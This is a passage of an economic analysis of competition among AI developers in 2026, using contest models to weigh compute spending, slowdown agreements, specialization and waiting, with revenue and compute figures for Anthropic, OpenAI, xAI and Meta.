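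Anthropic takes this risk seriously. Chan and Huamani report that its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study by saying that details of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Developers can also reach similar results independently. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own data and got a loss of 0.819, which thezvi reports is close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2's loss is 0.06 worse than that of the model that began producing the mathematical results, a gap of about four and a half months at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement.

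Rivals can also use the leader's products in their own research. A could rent B's best released model and give its researchers much of the help that B's researchers have, but the leader's private models are better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12x productivity gain at Anthropic was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If a rival could use only the older model but had the same compute for experiments, and labour and compute mattered equally, it would make discoveries at 71% of Anthropic's pace. These figures depend on the same weak polls, but they show how a developer could gain by delaying the release of a model that is good at research.

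### An agreed slowdown would help the follower first

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise a pause would only change who leads. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that the call does not describe its own development plans, according to thezvi.

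Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Suppose B reaches such a limit in year five of the running example, and the limit holds for a year. With shared algorithmic progress of sixfold a year, A's effective compute grows 18x a year, so A reaches the limit 3.1 months after B. For the remaining nine months or so, both have the same loss, and B's AI research loop cannot widen the gap on that measure.

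B could still use the year to get ahead in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan wants any agreement to make up for such gaps. Unless the agreement also covered hardware, A's compute would fall from 47% of B's to 36% during the pause. Once the limit lifted, B could apply the ideas it had developed that year with nearly three times A's compute.

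## What further hardware spending buys

A developer that is falling behind can try to buy more compute than it planned. The extra compute improves its chances in direct contests and lets it serve more customers. The value of that compute depends on the size of the prize, how close the contest already is, and whether the rival responds by buying more.

### What 10% more compute adds

Under the contest formula, A's log-odds of winning are k × ln R, so 1% more compute adds about 0.01 × k to them. The effect on the win probability P depends on how close the contest is:

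gain in P = k × P × (1 − P) × proportional rise in compute

The product P × (1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even and falls towards zero as either side becomes certain to win. With k = 1, 10% more compute adds 2.4 percentage points at even odds but only 0.8 points for a developer that already wins 90% of the time. The shortcut gives 2.5 and 0.9 because it is exact only for very small increases. With k = 0.5, the gains are half as large.

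In the running example, 10% more compute adds 2.1 percentage points to A's win rate both in year zero, when A wins 67% of contests, and in year five, when it wins 32%. By year five A has 243 times as much compute, so the same gain takes 243 times as much extra compute. If hardware delivers 40% more operations per dollar each year, that gain costs about 45 times as much as it did in year zero.

### The price of keeping up

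To keep its twofold lead, A has to match B's growth of 4x a year. One unit in the table is again the compute B starts with, and k is 1.

| Year | A's planned compute | Compute needed to keep R at 2 | Multiple of plan | A's chance on plan | A's chance if it matches B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 18 | 32 | 1.8 | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 54 | 128 | 2.4 | 46% | 67% |
| 5 | 486 | 2,048 | 4.2 | 32% | 67% |

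Suppose a unit costs $1 billion a year. In year three, A would have to spend an extra $74 billion to raise its chance of winning by 21 percentage points, which pays only if winning is worth more than about $350 billion that year. Drawing level with B would cost only $10 billion and add four points, so it pays if winning is worth more than about $240 billion. Staying close to a rival may therefore be worthwhile even for a developer that cannot afford to stay ahead.

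### Rivals can spend much of the prize competing for it

These calculations assume that B keeps to its plan. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modeled a contest in which each side chooses its spending with the other in mind. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V, neither gets its money back, and each rival's odds of winning are the ratio of its spending to the other's, raised to the power k.

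Each rival should keep spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. If A spends x, another 1% costs 0.01x and raises its expected prize by 0.01 × k × P × (1 − P) × V. The two are equal when

x = k × V × P × (1 − P)

For two equal rivals, P is one half, so each spends kV/4 and together they spend kV/2. With k = 1, they spend half the prize and each expects a profit of V/4. With k = 1.25, the exponent from Hex, they spend 62.5% of the prize. At k = 2 they spend all of it, and above that the formula no longer describes a stable outcome. More rivals also make the contest more wasteful. Four equal developers with k = 1 together spend three quarters of the prize.

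The equation applies to unequal rivals too. P × (1 − P) is the same for both, so each spends in proportion to what winning is worth to it. If B keeps spending twice as much as A, then B values the prize twice as highly, one of them has misjudged its value, or A cannot raise the money to spend more.

For k = 1, the best reply to a rival that spends y is to spend √(V × y) − y. The next table applies this formula to a prize of $400 billion.

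| B spends | A's best spending | A's chance of winning | A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | 75% | $225 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | $100 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | 25% | $25 billion |
| $324 billion | $36 billion | 10% | $4 billion |
| $400 billion | nothing | 0% | nothing |

A should raise its spending in response to B's only until B's spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value. Beyond that, A does better by cutting back. If B's budget doubles, a manager at A who asks for the same increase may therefore narrow the gap in compute but leave the company poorer.

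### When a laggard gives up

In Tullock's model with k at or below 1, a laggard always spends something until its rival spends as much as the prize is worth. With a higher k, a small budget gives almost no chance of winning, so A is better off quitting if its chance would be below 1 − 1/k even at its best level of spending. For the Hex exponent, that threshold is 20%, which A reaches when it has about a third of B's compute.

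Competition in a patent race can end before any firm has the invention. In a 1983 model, the economists Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied firms racing to invent something while watching each other's progress. If progress is predictable, a firm that is slightly ahead can match any effort by the follower and still finish first. The follower knows this and drops out, and the leader then slows down because nobody is chasing it. The follower stays only if it can jump ahead, such as through a lucky discovery or progress the leader cannot see. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that when luck matters, rivals try hardest while they are level, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

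AI developers can't see their rivals' unreleased models, and the results of training runs vary, so a developer that is behind has some reason to keep spending. The money it has already spent should not affect the decision. If developer A needs another $20 billion for a 10% chance at a $150 billion prize, it should stop, even if it has already spent $50 billion. If the chance is 15%, it should continue.

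### Second place also pays

Several AI developers can earn money at once, whereas a patent race has only one winner. If the runner-up gets a prize W, two equal rivals compete for the difference between the winner's prize V and W, and each spends k × (V − W)/4.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. First place was worth about $7 billion in revenue. With k = 1, that would justify each company spending $1.75 billion for the quarter, but Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute. Most of that spending needs another justification, either revenue from the customers the compute serves or the expectation of a far larger prize later.

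Some customers choose weaker models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* relays reports that businesses have moved some work to cheaper Chinese systems. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said his company doesn't always need the best model (Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026)).

Compute also keeps some of its value when its owner loses to a competitor. A developer with too many chips can rent them to a rival, whereas a firm that loses a patent race is left with research that nobody wants. This makes heavy spending less risky for any one developer, but only while others want the chips.

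### Anthropic earns more than OpenAI with less compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its October prospectus. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, at most 27% to paying customers, and at most 7% to free users. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44%. Revenue grew 14-fold in that time, to $16.3 billion, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold.

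In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.70, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). In the table, OpenAI's revenue for the first two quarters comes from Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*, and the quarterly compute figures are calculated from Anthropic's revenue and its published ratios.

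| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's compute spending | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.70 |
| Revenue added per extra dollar of compute | – | $3.15 | $1.22 |
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |

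The fourth row matters most when deciding whether to buy more compute. Sales, marketing and partner fees took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, according to Hindustan Times (2026). At that rate, the $1.22 leaves about 99 cents, so the extra compute in the third quarter roughly broke even before staff and other costs.

That probably understates its value. Research compute earns its return later, if at all, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity because demand had exceeded what it had ordered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that such capacity costs significantly more than Anthropic's long-term contracts. The operating loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

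OpenAI does not publish its quarterly compute spending, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend about $50 billion over the year (Anews' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026)). Spread evenly, that is $37.5 billion by the end of September. OpenAI's revenue over those nine months was $22.4 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of compute. Anthropic's revenue over the same period was $33.2 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports, on roughly $19 billion of compute, or $1.77 per dollar. OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half, so the even split probably understates its revenue per dollar. Even if it had spent only half the $50 billion by the end of September, that figure would have been 90 cents.

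The order was the opposite in 2025, when OpenAI brought in more per dollar of compute than Anthropic. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI brought in $13.1 billion, or about 80 cents per dollar spent on cloud compute. Big Technology reports that Anthropic brought in $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure, or about 63 cents per dollar. OpenAI had more compute in both years, so the compute ratio cannot explain the reversal. Jin and Driebusch attribute it to the success of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and to slower growth at ChatGPT.

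Accounting may exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Almost half of its revenue from January to June came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts those sales in full and pays for the compute behind them. Epoch AI notes that before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales and paid for none of that compute. Under OpenAI's old rule, Anthropic's revenue would have been around $10 billion, less than OpenAI's $12.4 billion. Its compute bill would also have been smaller.

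### Fixed commitments turn a slowdown into a loss

The Standard reports that about $448 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, including the $70 billion for the next twelve months. The rest of the $448 billion averages $116 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion. If Anthropic meets it, these payments will take about 60% of that year's revenue, the same share that compute took in the third quarter. If revenue stays at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, the payments will be 1.7 times revenue.

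Revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the second quarter's rate. Anthropic also owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

To cover the gap, Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised over $107 billion, including a private placement, and was valued at about $2 trillion once trading began (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)). The money raised, together with the $132 billion it held in September, would pay for just over half of what falls due by 2030. Anthropic has published no quarterly results since the listing, so investors have not yet seen whether the extra compute from the third quarter earned more in the fourth.

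OpenAI is also betting on growth. Stan reports that OpenAI's July plan has revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or almost 1.8x growth a year. Even with that growth, OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion over the period, with partners financing much of the construction. More recently, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI would burn roughly 80% more cash in 2026 than forecast.

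### More compute serves more users

Brockman's case for spending so much is that if the leading developers' models keep improving at about the same pace, the developer with the most compute will win, because there will not be enough compute to meet demand (Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supports his prediction of a shortage. The number of tokens the world can serve grows 3–4x a year, while demand for them seems to grow about 10x.

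By Anthropic's own figures, each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in $6.84. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research compute to serving customers would have increased its revenue by about $4 billion, or a quarter. The real gain would have been smaller, because the additional customers would have paid less than the average one. Still, Anthropic says demand exceeded its capacity throughout the period, so it gave up revenue to build its next models.

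It had a good reason to, because the margin on each customer depends on how much better its model is than the alternative. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if the best model does it and $7 if the next-best model does, and that running either model costs $1. If competition pushes the price of the next-best model down to $1, that model leaves the customer $6 better off. The leader can then charge up to $4:

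highest price = rival's price + difference in value to the customer

Suppose a leading developer's model does work worth $10 to a customer, a rival's does work worth $7, and each costs $1 to run. If the rival sells at cost, the leader can charge up to $4, of which $3 is margin. If the rival improves until its work is worth $9, the leader can charge only $2, of which $1 is margin. If the models are equally good, the price falls to $1 and the margin disappears. A developer that used all its compute to serve customers would therefore see its price fall as rivals improved.

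On tasks with a maximum score, the gap in value between two models shrinks as both approach that score, so margins should shrink too. Long, difficult tasks leave more room to charge a premium for a better model. Big Technology's article on the share listing describes Meta's Muse as a good product even though it runs on weaker models than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which suggests that some markets are already close to the point where a better model adds little value. OpenAI has cut the prices of its newest models to win customers. Anthropic has also lowered prices but says efficiency gains preserved its margins.

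A shortage of compute can hide this effect. A developer that can sell all it serves has no reason to cut its price to cost, even if its model is second best. Part of the 85 cents that Anthropic keeps from each dollar of revenue after serving costs may therefore come from the shortage rather than from its lead. The Information recently reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If the shortage is ending, Anthropic's margins over the next few quarters will show how much of its premium came from its model.

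### xAI and Meta: spending without a leading model

xAI and Meta are the usual examples of developers that spent heavily and got little for it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in May, counts five companies that could afford to develop a leading model and judges that three of them, xAI, Meta and Google, were not getting success for their money. xAI had built two giant data centers in record time but could not make use of the first, Colossus 1, and was handing it over to Anthropic. Meta had suffered from frequent changes of leadership and had never produced a leading general-purpose model.

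A company's total investment is a poor measure of how much compute its AI lab uses. Meta expects to invest about 1,400 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $140 billion) in 2026, according to Dagens PS, and Understanding AI notes that its capital spending now exceeds the cash its operations bring in. But much of Meta's hardware is used for other work, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta's lab was probably not the largest user of compute among the five, and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably used the least.

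xAI's weak position is roughly what one would expect from its compute use, so it is little evidence against the value of compute. Colossus 1 shows instead that a company can build data centers faster than it can assemble the people and methods to use them. Meta is harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows how much compute its lab has had.

The assessment of Google has proved the least accurate. In May, fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey of coding tools preferred Gemini. By October, Google's Argon model had scored above the company's own trend. Second Thoughts had warned against dismissing Google, given its chips, data and profits.

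xAI's hardware has not been a waste, either. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX comes to about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI earns at its third-quarter pace. As a developer, xAI has fallen behind, but as a landlord it has one of the largest incomes in the industry. That income is less secure than it looks, since Anthropic can give notice from early 2027.

### Specializing

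A developer with less compute overall can still have more in one field. In year five A has 47% of B's compute. If A uses 60% of its compute for coding and B uses 20%, A has 1.4 times as much as B in that field and wins 59% of contests with k = 1. In practice, general training also improves a model's code, so B's larger general model would offset some of that advantage.

Anthropic's rise fits this strategy. Second Thoughts describes how OpenAI spread its plans across video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping and a social network while Claude Code became the leading coding agent. OpenAI has since closed its video model, Sora, and concentrated on developers and businesses. Claude Code's lead has proved hard to defend. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has grown tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing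 their staff to use their own tools.

### Waiting for cheaper hardware

A can also wait, because the same result gets cheaper. With hardware improving 1.4x a year and algorithms 6x, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $5.9 billion in three months and $1.2 billion in a year. Training now makes sense only if having the model a year earlier is worth more than the $8.8 billion saved by waiting. Most of that saving comes from better algorithms, so it is much smaller if rivals keep theirs secret. With cheaper hardware alone, the run would still cost $7.1 billion after a year.

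Waiting to train a model is different from waiting to order chips. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, and developers that had ordered too little paid more. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, because it had to buy capacity at short notice. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who calls compute the company's biggest business dilemma, warns that buying too much could overstretch its finances.

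A can balance these two risks with a simple rule. Suppose compute costs $1 if A orders it in advance and $1.60 at short notice. A should order a unit in advance if the chance of needing it is above 1/1.60, or 63%. If A could rent out a unit it didn't need for 50 cents, the threshold would fall to 45%. So a developer should order more freely when chips are easy to rent out, and much more cautiously when rental rates are falling.

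### Choosing a response

A developer in A's position can make the choice in this order:

1. Estimate how much more profit a year first place would bring than second place. With k = 1, matching B's spending makes sense only while B spends less than about a quarter of that amount.
2. Check what the last purchase of compute earned. If partners and marketing take 19% of revenue, extra compute has to bring in at least $1.23 per dollar to cover its own cost. If unmet demand provides that much, A should buy the compute whatever B does.
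3. Ask whether B can respond. If B has spare credit, chips and power, it can restore the old ratio, and both will have spent more for nothing. Matching works best when B is short of one of them.
4. If matching fails these tests, look for a field in which A can put in more compute than B and customers will pay for the difference.
5. Postpone any training run whose value does not depend on being early, and order in advance only the capacity that passes the threshold above.

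The table lists signs that A has chosen badly.

| Choice | Signs that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Match B | Extra compute brings in less than $1.23 per dollar for several quarters; A's chips stand idle or rent for less than A pays; B speeds up and R keeps falling |
| Specialize | B's general model wins in A's own field; large customers replace A's product with their own |
| Wait | A turns customers away or buys capacity at short notice; A's lag grows by more than the expected month or so a year |

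One bad quarter is weak evidence that a developer is buying too much compute, because compute arrives in large blocks and revenue follows later. The evidence can also conflict, as it did in Anthropic's third quarter. Anthropic's extra compute earned just under the break-even figure, which suggests that the company was buying too much, yet it was short of capacity and paying a premium for more. The most likely explanation is that it had ordered too little in advance. Its most expensive large contract, with SpaceX, is also the easiest to leave, so Anthropic can correct part of that mistake in early 2027, when capacity it ordered earlier from Broadcom and AMD starts to arrive.
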